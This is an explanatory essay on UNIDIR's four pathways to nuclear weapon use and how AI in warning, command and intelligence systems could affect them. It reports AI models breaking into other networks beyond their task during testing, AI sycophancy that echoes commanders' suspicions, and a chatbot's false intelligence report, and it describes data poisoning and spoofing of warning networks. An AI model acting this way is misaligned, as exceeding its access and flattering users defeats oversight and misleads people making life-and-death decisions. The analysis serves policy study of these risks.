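# UNIDIR's pathways to nuclear weapon use and the effect of AI on them

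## What are the four pathways to nuclear use in UNIDIR's framework?

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous research institute within the United Nations. Wilfred Wan's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, which UNIDIR published in 2019, sorts the ways nuclear weapon use could come about into four "pathways": doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorized and accidental.

Wan, then a researcher at UNIDIR, wrote at a time when all nine nuclear-armed states were modernizing their arsenals and arms control treaties were under strain. Governments broadly agreed that they wanted to reduce nuclear risk but disagreed about how to do it. For example, some think taking missiles off high alert would reduce mistaken launches, while others think it would weaken deterrence and tempt an enemy to strike first. Wan proposed asking how a nuclear weapon might go off before debating measures.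 He took the idea from the political scientist Joseph Nye, who argued in 1984 that preventing a nuclear war has to begin with the likely paths into one.

### Some terms

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3, which Wan shortens to C3) is the people, procedures and equipment that warn leaders of an attack, help them decide how to respond, and carry their orders to the forces. Early warning, the first part of NC3, uses infrared satellites that detect the heat of a rocket launch, radars that pick up the missile later in its flight, and software that processes the data from both. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the slower work of finding and tracking an adversary's forces in peacetime and war.

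A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive a nuclear attack for it to retaliate. Much of deterrence depends on this, since an attacker who cannot prevent retaliation gains little by striking first. Some states also keep the option of launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate incoming missiles, before they land. This allows a state to use missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos. But it leaves a leader only minutes to decide based on sensor data, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

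### Why four categories and not two

Researchers usually divide nuclear use into intentional and inadvertent, and count accidents, mistakes and unauthorized launches as inadvertent. Wan thinks this division fails in an important case. Suppose a faulty sensor leads a leader to sincerely believe that enemy missiles are on their way, and the leader orders a launch. The order is deliberate, but the war is still a mistake. Neither category accounts for both the faulty sensor and the decision by a person with full authority.

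Wan thinks a third category labeled "otherwise" doesn't help. He also considers a 2018 scheme by Sico van der Meer of Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations, which divides nuclear use into unauthorized use, unintended use, and intended use based on incorrect assumptions. This scheme covers false alarms, but not intended use by a state whose assumptions are correct.

Wan's four categories do not include "incidental" use. The word appears in his discussion of escalatory use, where it describes a strike on satellites. The phrase "by intent, incident or accident" appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, a policy brief from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and does not come from Wan's scheme.

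### Doctrinal use

The first pathway is use in line with a state's declared policy, including in circumstances the policy leaves vague. Most declared policies centre on retaliation. China and India set the strictest limits by promising not to use nuclear weapons first, although India said in 2003 that it kept the option of using them in response to a major biological or chemical attack. Other states leave themselves more room. As Wan recounts, the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review gave nuclear weapons a role in deterring "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", which the Pentagon illustrated with examples but did not define. Russia's 2014 military doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence.

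In practice, a handful of leaders decide whether the state's existence is in jeopardy, and Wan adds that anticipating an attack might be enough to convince them. Doctrinal use therefore covers much more than retaliation for a nuclear strike. It has probably grown since he wrote, because Wan reports in an essay for the Global Challenges Foundation (2025) that some nuclear-armed states have amended their official policies to widen the circumstances in which they would consider nuclear use.

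### Escalatory use

Escalatory use grows out of a crisis or an ongoing war. It is the broadest of the four pathways and includes both pre-emptive strikes and the use of battlefield weapons. Wan's main historical example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the US Navy dropped depth charges and hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface. The Americans did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. Not all the Soviet crews understood the signal, and the captain of one submarine told an officer to ready its nuclear torpedo for battle. By some accounts, he could not reach the General Staff in Moscow and decided against firing only after consulting his officers, including the brigade's chief of staff.

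A second route to escalation is an attack that weakens a state's ability to retaliate, or looks as if it might. Early-warning and communication satellites often serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which specialists call entanglement. An enemy who disables such a satellite to win a conventional battle also blinds the nuclear force, and the victim may read this incidental strike as the start of a nuclear attack. Hypersonic glide vehicles raise a similar worry because the defender may not know until the last moment what the weapon is aimed at, or whether its warhead is nuclear.

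### Unauthorized use

In this pathway, the state has not sanctioned the use. Wan includes two rather different dangers here, one of which is use by an insider. During the coup of August 1991, eight members of the Soviet government seized power for about 72 hours, and Mikhail Gorbachev lost contact with the outside world, including the officers who handled his nuclear communications. Loyal officers reportedly disabled his nuclear briefcase, and the two others, held by the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, reportedly stopped working too. Even so, civilian control over the Soviet arsenal had lapsed.

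The other danger is nuclear terrorism. Al-Qaida tried for nearly a decade to acquire or develop nuclear weapons. Islamic State obtained about 40 kilograms of low-enriched uranium from scientific institutions in Iraq, but this was far short of what a nuclear bomb requires. Experts consider a "dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive material far more plausible than a nuclear one. Wan bases the case for taking the threat seriously mostly on terrorists' demonstrated intent and on the black market that the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan supplied for decades, whose full extent nobody has established.

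### Accidental use

The last pathway is use caused by technical or human error. In 1979 a simulation of a Soviet missile attack entered the live warning system at the North American air defence command. The report of a launch reached the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who learned that it was false before he telephoned the president.

*The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, describes the better-known case, which took place at the Soviet Union's Serpukhov-15 command centre outside Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. The warning system reported one American intercontinental missile and then, within seconds, four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had no time for a systems check. According to Wan, he acted on gut instinct and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had falsely triggered a satellite's sensors.

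Neither of these alarms reached a person with the authority to launch, so we can't learn from them what a president or general secretary would have done. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist whom Wan cites, calls the idea of a permanently high risk of nuclear use a myth, and credits the record of non-use since 1945 to sound management more than to luck. Wan replies that even good management has to change as the technology around nuclear weapons does. He also cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are close to inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack between steps.

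### Remedies

For each pathway Wan sets out a few aims and a basket of measures, most of them proposals that others had already made.

| Pathway | Aims | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal | Stigmatize use; narrow the conditions for it; clarify doctrine | No-first-use pledges; ruling out a nuclear reply to cyberattack; talks on thresholds |
| Escalatory | Make behaviour more predictable; strengthen restraint; prevent crises | Hotlines; lower readiness; a clearer gap between nuclear and conventional systems; notice of missile tests |
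| Unauthorized | Deny physical and digital access; assess the risk better | Global tracking of weapons-usable material; independent oversight; intelligence exchange |
| Accidental | Strengthen safety features; improve operator control; contain errors | Code locks on weapons; a two-person rule; two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack; joint monitoring of launches |

Wan lists these measures without weighing them against each other, and several are contested. Military planners often want doctrine to stay vague, because an adversary who doesn't know where the threshold lies may stay further from it. Other measures are agreed but then stall. The United States and Russia agreed in 1998 to set up a joint centre for sharing data on missile launches, three years after the Russian military mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible incoming missile. They signed a detailed memorandum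 in 2000, but by 2019 had taken no further steps to put it into practice.

### How the pathways run together

Wan says the categories are not "hard and fast", and a crisis tends to make several of them more likely at once. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, President Kennedy publicly promised a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if Cuba launched a nuclear missile against any country in the Western hemisphere, which expanded the circumstances for doctrinal use. Forces on both sides went to higher alert, which created unforeseen ways for the machinery to fail. The submarine captain nearly fired, which would have been escalatory use. There is some dispute over whether he needed an order from Moscow; if he did, the launch would have counted as unauthorized use.

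Wan built the scheme partly to deal with false alarms. Suppose a state keeps its missiles ready for launch on warning, and its declared policy is to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Its satellites report a salvo that does not exist, and officers pass the report up to the leader. With a few minutes left, the leader orders retaliation, and the crews verify the order and fire. Every step after the false report follows the rules. This looks like doctrinal use, because a legitimate authority carries out a policy that the state announced in advance. But it originates in an accident, so Wan lists use "driven by false alarm" as an example of the accidental pathway. Elsewhere he writes that tampering with warning data could set off doctrinal or escalatory use on false premises.

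The four categories still have the problem that made the two-category division fail, because the same launch fits two of them. But Wan allows his categories to overlap and gives each its own remedies, so we can ask what would have stopped this launch. A second, independent type of sensor might have stopped it, but a no-first-use pledge would not have, because the leader believes the other side has already fired. A rule that the state replies only after warheads have exploded on its territory would work, but a government will accept such a rule only if it trusts its second-strike capability to survive. Crisis prevention, which Wan puts under escalation, also matters, because the same five blips on a screen are easier to disbelieve in a quiet week than during a confrontation.

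### Rival schemes

In a 2025 paper on military AI for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer instead use three categories common in the literature on escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when a state does not foresee that its action will cause it (usually because it has unknowingly crossed a rival's threshold), and accidental when it results from mistaken or unauthorized actions.

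The three-way scheme separates two cases that Wan puts on the same escalatory pathway. In one, a general fires a battlefield nuclear weapon to stop an armoured column. In the other, a general's conventional strike happens to hit a nuclear command post. The first general may not have made an error, and if he did, it was very different from the second's. However, the three-way scheme groups the rogue colonel with the faulty satellite, even though better locks on weapons might stop the colonel but would not fix the satellite. It also starts from a conventional conflict that intensifies, so it does not cover a terrorist bomb in peacetime.

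A United Nations working paper that Austria submitted for the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty uses different wording, referring to "accidental, mistaken, unauthorized or intentional" detonations. A Clingendael brief (2023) on Russia's war against Ukraine covers only inadvertent escalation and identifies four mechanisms behind it: uncertainty over whether an opponent's intentions are defensive, the habits of military organizations, the complexity of information, and entanglement.

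### What became of the framework

Wan reprinted his report in UNIDIR's *Nuclear Risk Reduction: Closing Pathways to Use* (2020), where other specialists apply the approach to particular regions and technologies. Tanya Ogilvie-White's chapter on Northeast Asia applies it most directly, giving a hypothetical scenario for each pathway, including a strike against North Korea's weapons programme and a missile malfunction.

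In 2023 UNIDIR used the four types to structure a retreat in Montreux for 14 non-governmental experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Baklitskiy and Opatowski (2024) report in *Nuclear Risks* that the participants treated the list as non-exhaustive. One expert preferred to separate traditional security risks, mainly those between the great powers, from non-traditional ones such as the security of nuclear material. The retreat's version of the table adds that escalatory use "may or may not be doctrinal", so the escalatory and doctrinal types can overlap by definition.

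The four-pathway framework has not become standard, even at UNIDIR. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski, 2026), a compendium of proposals states made between 2015 and 2024, groups them by eight kinds of measure rather than by pathway. One of the eight is the governance of technology, including AI. Opatowski also finds that states still have no common understanding of what risk reduction is.

### AI in the 2019 report

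The original text discusses AI only briefly, under accidental risk. Wan notes a suggestion that machine learning and autonomous systems could take over some data searching and analysis, and so give commanders a better picture of events. But he cautions that new technical components make the whole system more complex and can contain faults that its operators do not see. He also mentions calls for states to commit to keeping people in decisions that involve early warning and command. He doesn't say which of these considerations weighs more.

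Other authors later took up the remaining pathways. Anna Péczeli of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory adopted Wan's categories in a study for US Strategic Command, *How Do Non-State Entities … Impact Escalation and Deterrence?* (2023). She thinks it remains very hard for an outside group to break into NC3 and launch a weapon. She considers it more plausible that such a group would release forged audio or video, which AI makes cheap to produce, during a crisis in which leaders already expect the worst of each other and have no time to check it. She places that danger under both escalatory and accidental use.

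## Does AI in early warning and command systems make accidental or unauthorized use more likely?

AI could make accidental nuclear use more likely even if it made every sensor in a warning system more accurate. Much of the protection against false alarms comes from separate checks that are unlikely to fail together, but if the same software handles the data from all of them, one fault in it can affect them all. AI helps both people trying to cause an unauthorized launch and people trying to prevent one, but deceiving a legitimate leader into ordering a launch is probably easier than bypassing that leader.

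The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* describes the standard for NC3 as "always-never". Weapons must always be ready when a legitimate authority orders their use, and neither an accident nor an unauthorized person must ever be able to set them off. These demands conflict because a warning system that misses nothing will raise more false alarms, while one that raises very few may miss a real attack. A government that relies on launch on warning will not accept the risk of missing an attack.

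### What is in use and what is only proposed

Computers have handled parts of nuclear warning for decades. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe the older programs as sets of if-then rules that people wrote by hand. Such programs are reliable in predictable settings but often do badly in situations their writers did not foresee. Most current worry is about machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from data and stores them as a large set of numbers that nobody can read as rules.

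*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early warning as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the results. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) buys commercial technology for the armed forces. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* solicitation, open until 24 September 2026, invited companies to offer AI that combines satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence into one picture of space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents this as a tool for missile defence. The solicitation does not mention nuclear retaliation, but nuclear warning uses the same kinds of data.

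Little else is publicly known. Herbert Lin of Stanford University notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that nobody outside government knows specifically how any country uses AI in nuclear command. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. But he also quotes the then head of US Strategic Command telling the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making".

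In 2024, Scharre and Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they report that the Pentagon has given nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some nuclear work continues, for example on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. This fits what Scharre and his co-authors expected in 2019, when they thought risk-averse bureaucracies were unlikely to lead in using machine learning for nuclear operations. They thought states that doubt their second-strike capability would be an exception and would accept more risk from automation.

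### Detection

When a warning satellite detects heat, software has to determine whether it comes from a missile. AI could compare the infrared signature with those of earlier launches. Northrop's program analyzes an object's speed, shape and altitude. If this works, operators have fewer false tracks and more time for the rest. Agahi adds that AI could look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Technical failures have caused several of the known false alarms.

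The same network may fail to recognize a missile unlike any in its training data, or mistake a rare natural event for a launch, as the Soviet system did with sunlight in 1983. Chaudhry and Klein (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, think errors are especially likely in NC3 because states have used nuclear weapons in only one war, so the relevant data are sparse. This argument is weaker for detection, because states test missiles and launch space rockets every year, which gives developers plenty of real launches for training a network and checking its accuracy. But nobody has recordings of a mass attack with hundreds of missiles and decoys.

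### Fusion

The next step is to combine the different sensors' reports. Lin thinks AI could resolve conflicting signals faster. DIU wants results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and ideally within two. But a satellite and a radar are valuable as a pair because they work differently, so something that fools one will seldom fool the other. If one AI model processes both feeds, a flaw in the model can produce the same false missile detection in each.

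The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose the chance of a real attack in some short period is 1 in 10 million, and a sensor detects 99% of real attacks but gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 periods without one. Over 10 billion periods, the sensor would catch 990 of the 1,000 real attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so a single alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real. The table gives the results for arrangements with two sensors, where an alarm counts only if both report it.

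| Arrangement | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 100,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 980 | 1 | About 99.9% |
| Two sensors; a shared AI layer makes a tenth of false alarms common to both | 980 | 10,000 | About 9% |
| As above, but AI also cuts each sensor's false alarms tenfold | 980 | 1,000 | About 50% |

In the last row, AI makes each sensor ten times better, but the pair still gives a thousand times as many false alarms as two sensors without AI. Real sensors are never perfectly independent, so 99.9% overstates the performance of a system without AI. Designers could also limit the false alarms by training a separate model for each sensor on separate data. But testing the sensors one at a time will show only that each has improved, not that the pair gives more false alarms.

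The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If that chance was 1 in 1,000, as it might be in a severe crisis, an alarm from one sensor is about 99% likely to be real.

### Assessment

When missiles appear to be in the air, someone has to judge whether they are an attack. AI could quickly gather relevant intelligence, but Agahi doubts that it would understand the political and military context. Stanislav Petrov relied on context to judge a warning in 1983, according to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025). He thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and he knew that the warning system was new.

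Lin makes a similar point about the 1979 false alarm, when a training tape ended up in a live American warning computer. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so an AI that integrated those data would almost certainly have reported an attack. Only someone who looked beyond the data could have known the alarm was false. But an AI connected directly to each satellite and radar, upstream of the computer with the tape, would not have received the tape's false data.

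Scarce data are a much bigger problem here than in detection. Messmer points out that there is little data from nuclear crises, and that peacetime data may be a poor guide to how states behave in a crisis. Officers would also find it hard to check a neural network's reasoning. DIU asks for confidence scores and a record of where each piece of data came from. The record would help because an operator could go back to the original sensor. The value of the scores is more doubtful, because the system's makers would need many past cases to know whether it is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, and there has never been a nuclear missile attack.

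### Presentation

Finally, a leader has to take in the result. Messmer thinks faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns instead that AI will speed up decisions until people have to rely on it to keep up. Both could be right, because a missile's flight time does not change, so faster processing saves minutes that governments can use for a second check or a faster launch. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also warn that current AI could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots.

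The most commonly raised danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that turns satellite data into a high-confidence recommendation to a national leader. A human remains in the loop but knows only what the machine has reported. Shanahan thinks time pressure and stress make over-trust worse. He adds that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they see, because it can enter through ordinary intelligence systems that feed into nuclear ones.

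The evidence for automation bias comes from outside nuclear command. American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were involved. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reports that, after an analyst used AI to produce a false report about a Chinese ship, the US military made plans in spring 2026 to act on it. Nuclear warning officers may be more sceptical than Patriot crews, since they know about the famous false alarms. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) points out that operators can also err by distrusting a system completely and hesitating when the warning is real.

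### Which uses are worth the risk?

Lin thinks the mostly negative commentary on AI and nuclear weapons covers only a small part of the subject. Uses range from letting a computer decide to launch, which nobody seriously proposes, to autocomplete in a word processor, which nobody minds. He offers six criteria for judging the uses in between. A use is less risky if mistakes have minor consequences, businesses already do something similar, people have time to review the output, they can check it against a clear ground truth, the rest of the system can run without the AI, and there is some way to contain the worst failure.

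Predicting when a missile part will wear out does well on nearly all of these criteria. So does spotting a failing sensor in peacetime, because an engineer can inspect it. Declaring that an attack is under way does badly on nearly all of them. Filtering false missile tracks is harder to judge because test launches provide a ground truth, but the stakes are enormous and there is little time for review.

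Lin admits that the criteria have no common scale, and suggests that the more of them a use of AI meets, the more sense it makes. Counting criteria this way could mislead, since a use might meet five and still be unacceptable because it fails the sixth. He also argues that nobody can judge AI in command systems without considering the forces those systems control. A country that gave up its vulnerable silo-based missiles would have less reason to launch on a warning, so an error by the AI would matter less.

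### A numerical ceiling on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan want to judge the whole system by its results. They suggest that states could agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below, for example, 1 in 10 million per year, and leave each state to work out how. The idea comes from civil nuclear power. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a reactor should have a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation.

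Regulators estimate such risks with event trees. An analyst starts with an initial failure, lists the safeguards that could stop it, and multiplies the failure's estimated frequency by the estimated probability that each safeguard fails. Saltini and Pan use the example of an AI that invents threat data. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens once in ten years. Redundant systems fail to correct the error one time in 100, operators fail to catch it one time in 100, and a leader who receives the warning orders a launch one time in 100. The risk is then 1 in 10 million per year, which equals the ceiling.

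Nobody can measure a risk this small directly. Nuclear-armed states have had their weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years without an accidental launch. By a standard statistical rule, this record can rule out (with 95% confidence) only risks higher than about 1 in 170 per state per year. Confirming a risk as low as 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million years without an accident. The figure therefore has to come from estimates of how often each part fails, and it will be badly wrong if the parts fail together. If the redundant system in the example runs on similar AI and repeats the mistake half the time, the risk is fifty times higher.

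Saltini and Pan accept much of this. They say the method handles human and organizational failures poorly, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees by itself. A better reason may be that event trees can show which of two designs is safer even when the absolute risk estimates are unreliable.

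### Intruders and insiders

Event trees are less useful against an opponent who looks for the weakest branch. Chaudhry and Klein expect AI to help attackers find unknown software flaws and write convincing messages that trick or blackmail people in nuclear command. But Péczeli still seems right that outsiders would find it very hard to break into NC3 and launch a weapon. The best-known report of hacking a nuclear-armed state's missiles is a 2017 Washington Post story, recounted in Computer Weekly's *Nuclear weapons cyber attack risk relatively high says report*. It describes the United States infiltrating parts of North Korea's missile systems and making tests fail, which is the opposite of causing a launch.

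Attackers could also target the AI itself. In data poisoning, they slip doctored examples into the training data so that the network learns, for instance, to ignore one type of missile. In spoofing, they give the trained network an input designed to make it detect something that isn't there. Horowitz and colleagues noted that networks can make such mistakes with high confidence, and that in 2019 there were partial defences but no known solution.

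Neither attack requires access to a launch system. If a spoofed warning leads a president to order retaliation, the launch is authorized even though the intrusion was not. Under Wan's framework, this would count as accidental, doctrinal or escalatory use, as with other false alarms, so much of the cyber danger falls outside the unauthorized pathway. *The Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (Wan, Kastelic and Krabill, 2021), a later UNIDIR paper, also discusses cyber operations in terms of escalatory risk.

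AI may be more useful against insiders. The US military continuously checks people who work with nuclear weapons for signs such as debt, drug misuse and security violations. Lin suggests that AI could go through this information and flag cases for human review. It could also help confirm people's identity at the door, for example from the way they walk. Base rates are a problem here too. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 staff members is dangerous, and that AI flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else. Only about one flag in 100 would be correct. But a wrong flag might lead to nothing worse than an interview, and the reviewer has days to look into it.

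Horowitz and colleagues point out that a government that fears a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people can control them. This leaves fewer people who could go rogue, but also fewer who could refuse or obstruct an illegitimate order. During the Soviet coup of 1991, loyal officers reportedly disabled Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase.

### An AI that exceeds its instructions

The unauthorized actors Wan describes are all people. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal testing. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, compares this to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it. By that comparison, a similar failure in a nuclear system would be a malfunction and count as accidental use. Biddle reports that others in the industry took the incidents as a sign of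 computers with bad intentions, which would make the AI more like a rogue officer. Wan's definition of unauthorized use as "non-sanctioned use" could cover this too, since he gives rogue officials only as an example.

The choice matters because safeguards against accidents are often designed for random faults, while safeguards against insiders are designed for someone looking for a way around them. A system that breaks into a network to finish its task behaves more like the insider, whether or not it has intentions. Shanahan expects it to be far harder to enforce prohibitions on AI agents than to direct them to specific tasks. This is a reason to make it physically impossible for agents to reach launch systems. Code locks and a two-person rule, which Wan lists as protection against accidents, would also help. But none of these measures would stop an agent in a neighbouring network from corrupting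 the data that a leader relies on.

### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out new fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are periodic, independent examinations of nuclear and related systems, meant to minimize the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Isabelle Williams, who makes the organization's case, argues that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. Her account sounds more alarming than Shanahan's partly because she counts systems outside NC3.

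Williams thinks earlier reviews relied on assumptions that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central, and that testing can establish whether a technology works. She also says that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

A state can review its own systems without trusting a rival or inspecting its systems, so a review is easier to start than an arms control agreement. It could also catch shared faults that tests of individual sensors miss, provided the reviewers see the whole chain from satellite to leader. Keeping the review up to date may be harder, because DIU counts automated retraining in a bidder's favour, and the model that reviewers examine may no longer be in use when they finish their report.

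## Could AI in intelligence and decision support push a crisis towards nuclear use?

AI could push a crisis towards nuclear use even if every government kept the technology out of its nuclear forces. It could make a state fear for its second-strike capability, or give leaders a wrong or rushed picture of what an adversary is doing. A wrong picture is probably the more pressing danger, because destroying a whole nuclear force takes far more than good intelligence, while a chatbot's mistake has already brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship.

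In their June 2025 paper for SIPRI, Chernavskikh and Palayer ask whether military AI outside nuclear systems creates new risks, worsens old ones or changes the nature of nuclear escalation, but they don't settle the question. The mechanisms they describe fit Wan's escalatory pathway, although they don't use his pathways themselves.

### Finding missiles and submarines

Mobile missiles and submarines can survive a first strike because the enemy doesn't know where they are. Surveillance produces more images and signals than analysts can examine, and AI can pick out the few that deserve a closer look. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied thousands of procurement requests that China's military published in 2023 and 2024. The requests show its interest in AI for surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting.

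Private companies now claim to do such tracking too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Jing'an, a Chinese firm, said it had located more than 100 US warships within days by cross-checking ship and flight data. The firm also said that to AI "there is no absolute 'stealth'", according to the Daily Herald. American officials doubt that such firms can penetrate US stealth communications. Ship and flight data would also reveal little about a submerged missile submarine, which broadcasts no position.

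If tracking did become good enough, both sides would have a reason to strike early. The owner of the missiles might launch them before losing them, and the adversary might think it could destroy them all. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that perceived vulnerability can be enough to create this pressure. A government that overestimates its rival's AI therefore has the same reason to launch early as one whose missiles really are exposed.

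The usual reply is that finding a missile does not guarantee destroying it, because the attacker must also track each launcher until a weapon arrives, and the weapon must then work. The table uses invented numbers for a state with ten mobile launchers and assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others.

| Situation | Chance of finding each launcher | Chance of tracking it until the strike | Chance that the strike destroys it | Chance that all ten are lost |
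|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50% | 80% | 90% | 0.004% |
| AI improves finding | 95% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Finding becomes perfect | 100% | 80% | 90% | 4% |
| Every step becomes excellent | 97% | 97% | 97% | 40% |

Even perfect detection gives the attacker only a 4% chance of complete success. With 100 launchers, the chance in the last row falls to about 1 in 10,000. These results fit Chernavskikh and Palayer's conclusion that large and varied arsenals will probably remain secure in the near term, while smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

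The last row is still worrying for the small state. An attacker should hesitate, because there is a 60% chance that at least one missile survives. But the small state faces a 40% chance of losing all its missiles in an attack, so it may not want to wait for one.

Owners can also hide their launchers better by using decoys, keeping radios silent and moving the launchers when no satellite is overhead. AI could help them plan this, and they could also try to spoof the adversary's AI. It's hard to say whether hiding or finding will improve faster. Hiding also carries a risk in a crisis, because an adversary who sees launchers leaving their bases may think an attack is coming.

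### Attacks on shared systems

Entanglement, where nuclear and conventional forces share systems, means that a state using AI could also threaten a nuclear force without intending to. Chernavskikh and Palayer give the example of a state that uses AI in a sophisticated cyberattack on a shared space system, which the victim might mistake for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. Entanglement also affects missiles. Russia's Iskander system, for example, launches missiles that may carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

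They think AI makes this more likely if it makes such operations look more effective, since planners might then approve an attack they would once have rejected. Software that ranks targets by military value could also put a communications centre near the top of the list without any information about its nuclear role. Planners can exclude sensitive sites in advance, but only those they know about, and states tend to keep such details secret.

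Some evidence suggests that states do not always react as feared. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to think that a nuclear strike would follow. If the United States had damaged the same radar, Russia might have interpreted it very differently.

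### Less time to judge

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the most cited recent example of how little time leaders may have. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases. One of the bases, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

That July, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to determine whether an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead. The figure comes from a Pakistani politician with an interest in portraying India as reckless. A BrahMos covers roughly 30 to 40 kilometres in that time, much less than its full flight, so he was presumably counting from when Pakistani forces detected the missile.

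Some commentators on the strikes also say that the missile's guidance used AI. Sanaullah's reported remark was about the time and the warhead, and the warning would have been about as short with any other guidance system. AI might help a defender identify the type of missile sooner, but a radar track doesn't show what kind of warhead it carries. As with other warnings, the safest response for a state that trusts its second-strike capability is to wait for the impact.

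AI could also shorten the time for judgment in slower parts of a war. If one side finds and strikes targets faster, the other has to respond faster or lose more forces. Chernavskikh and Palayer think the danger is greatest for states that can launch within minutes, such as Russia and the United States, and smaller for China and India, which typically store warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime. The danger also depends on how many people must agree to a launch. In some countries the leader can decide alone, while China may require a collective decision.

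### Advice that commanders cannot check

Decision-support systems can describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend what to do. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that even a system that only describes can influence a commander, for example through the wording and layout of its output. They also think AI can calculate where a ballistic missile will land, because that depends on physics, but may do badly at inferring an adversary's intentions, which are mostly what leaders need to know in a nuclear crisis.

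A commander who can't see the reasons for a recommendation has trouble arguing with it, and automation bias makes this worse. The advice might also favour attacking over waiting, which opacity alone would not explain. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest that the training data may be biased, or that AI lacks people's moral and social restraints, such as the taboo against using nuclear weapons. The way staffs use these tools could also contribute. A system that searches for threats produces a report when it finds one, but the commander may never hear about the many searches that found nothing.

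AI systems may also favour what the commander already believes. In *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, Liu describes an article in the Chinese military's newspaper warning that AI models cater to users' preferences, even endorsing blatant errors. In a crisis, an officer who suspects an attack could ask an AI to assess the evidence, and the AI could simply repeat the suspicion in more detail.

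### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

The clearest known case of AI misleading a military during a war occurred in spring 2026, when the United States was fighting Iran. Lillis and Cohen of CNN reported it on 18 September 2026, and Schuler (2026) describes it in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence related to the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons program.

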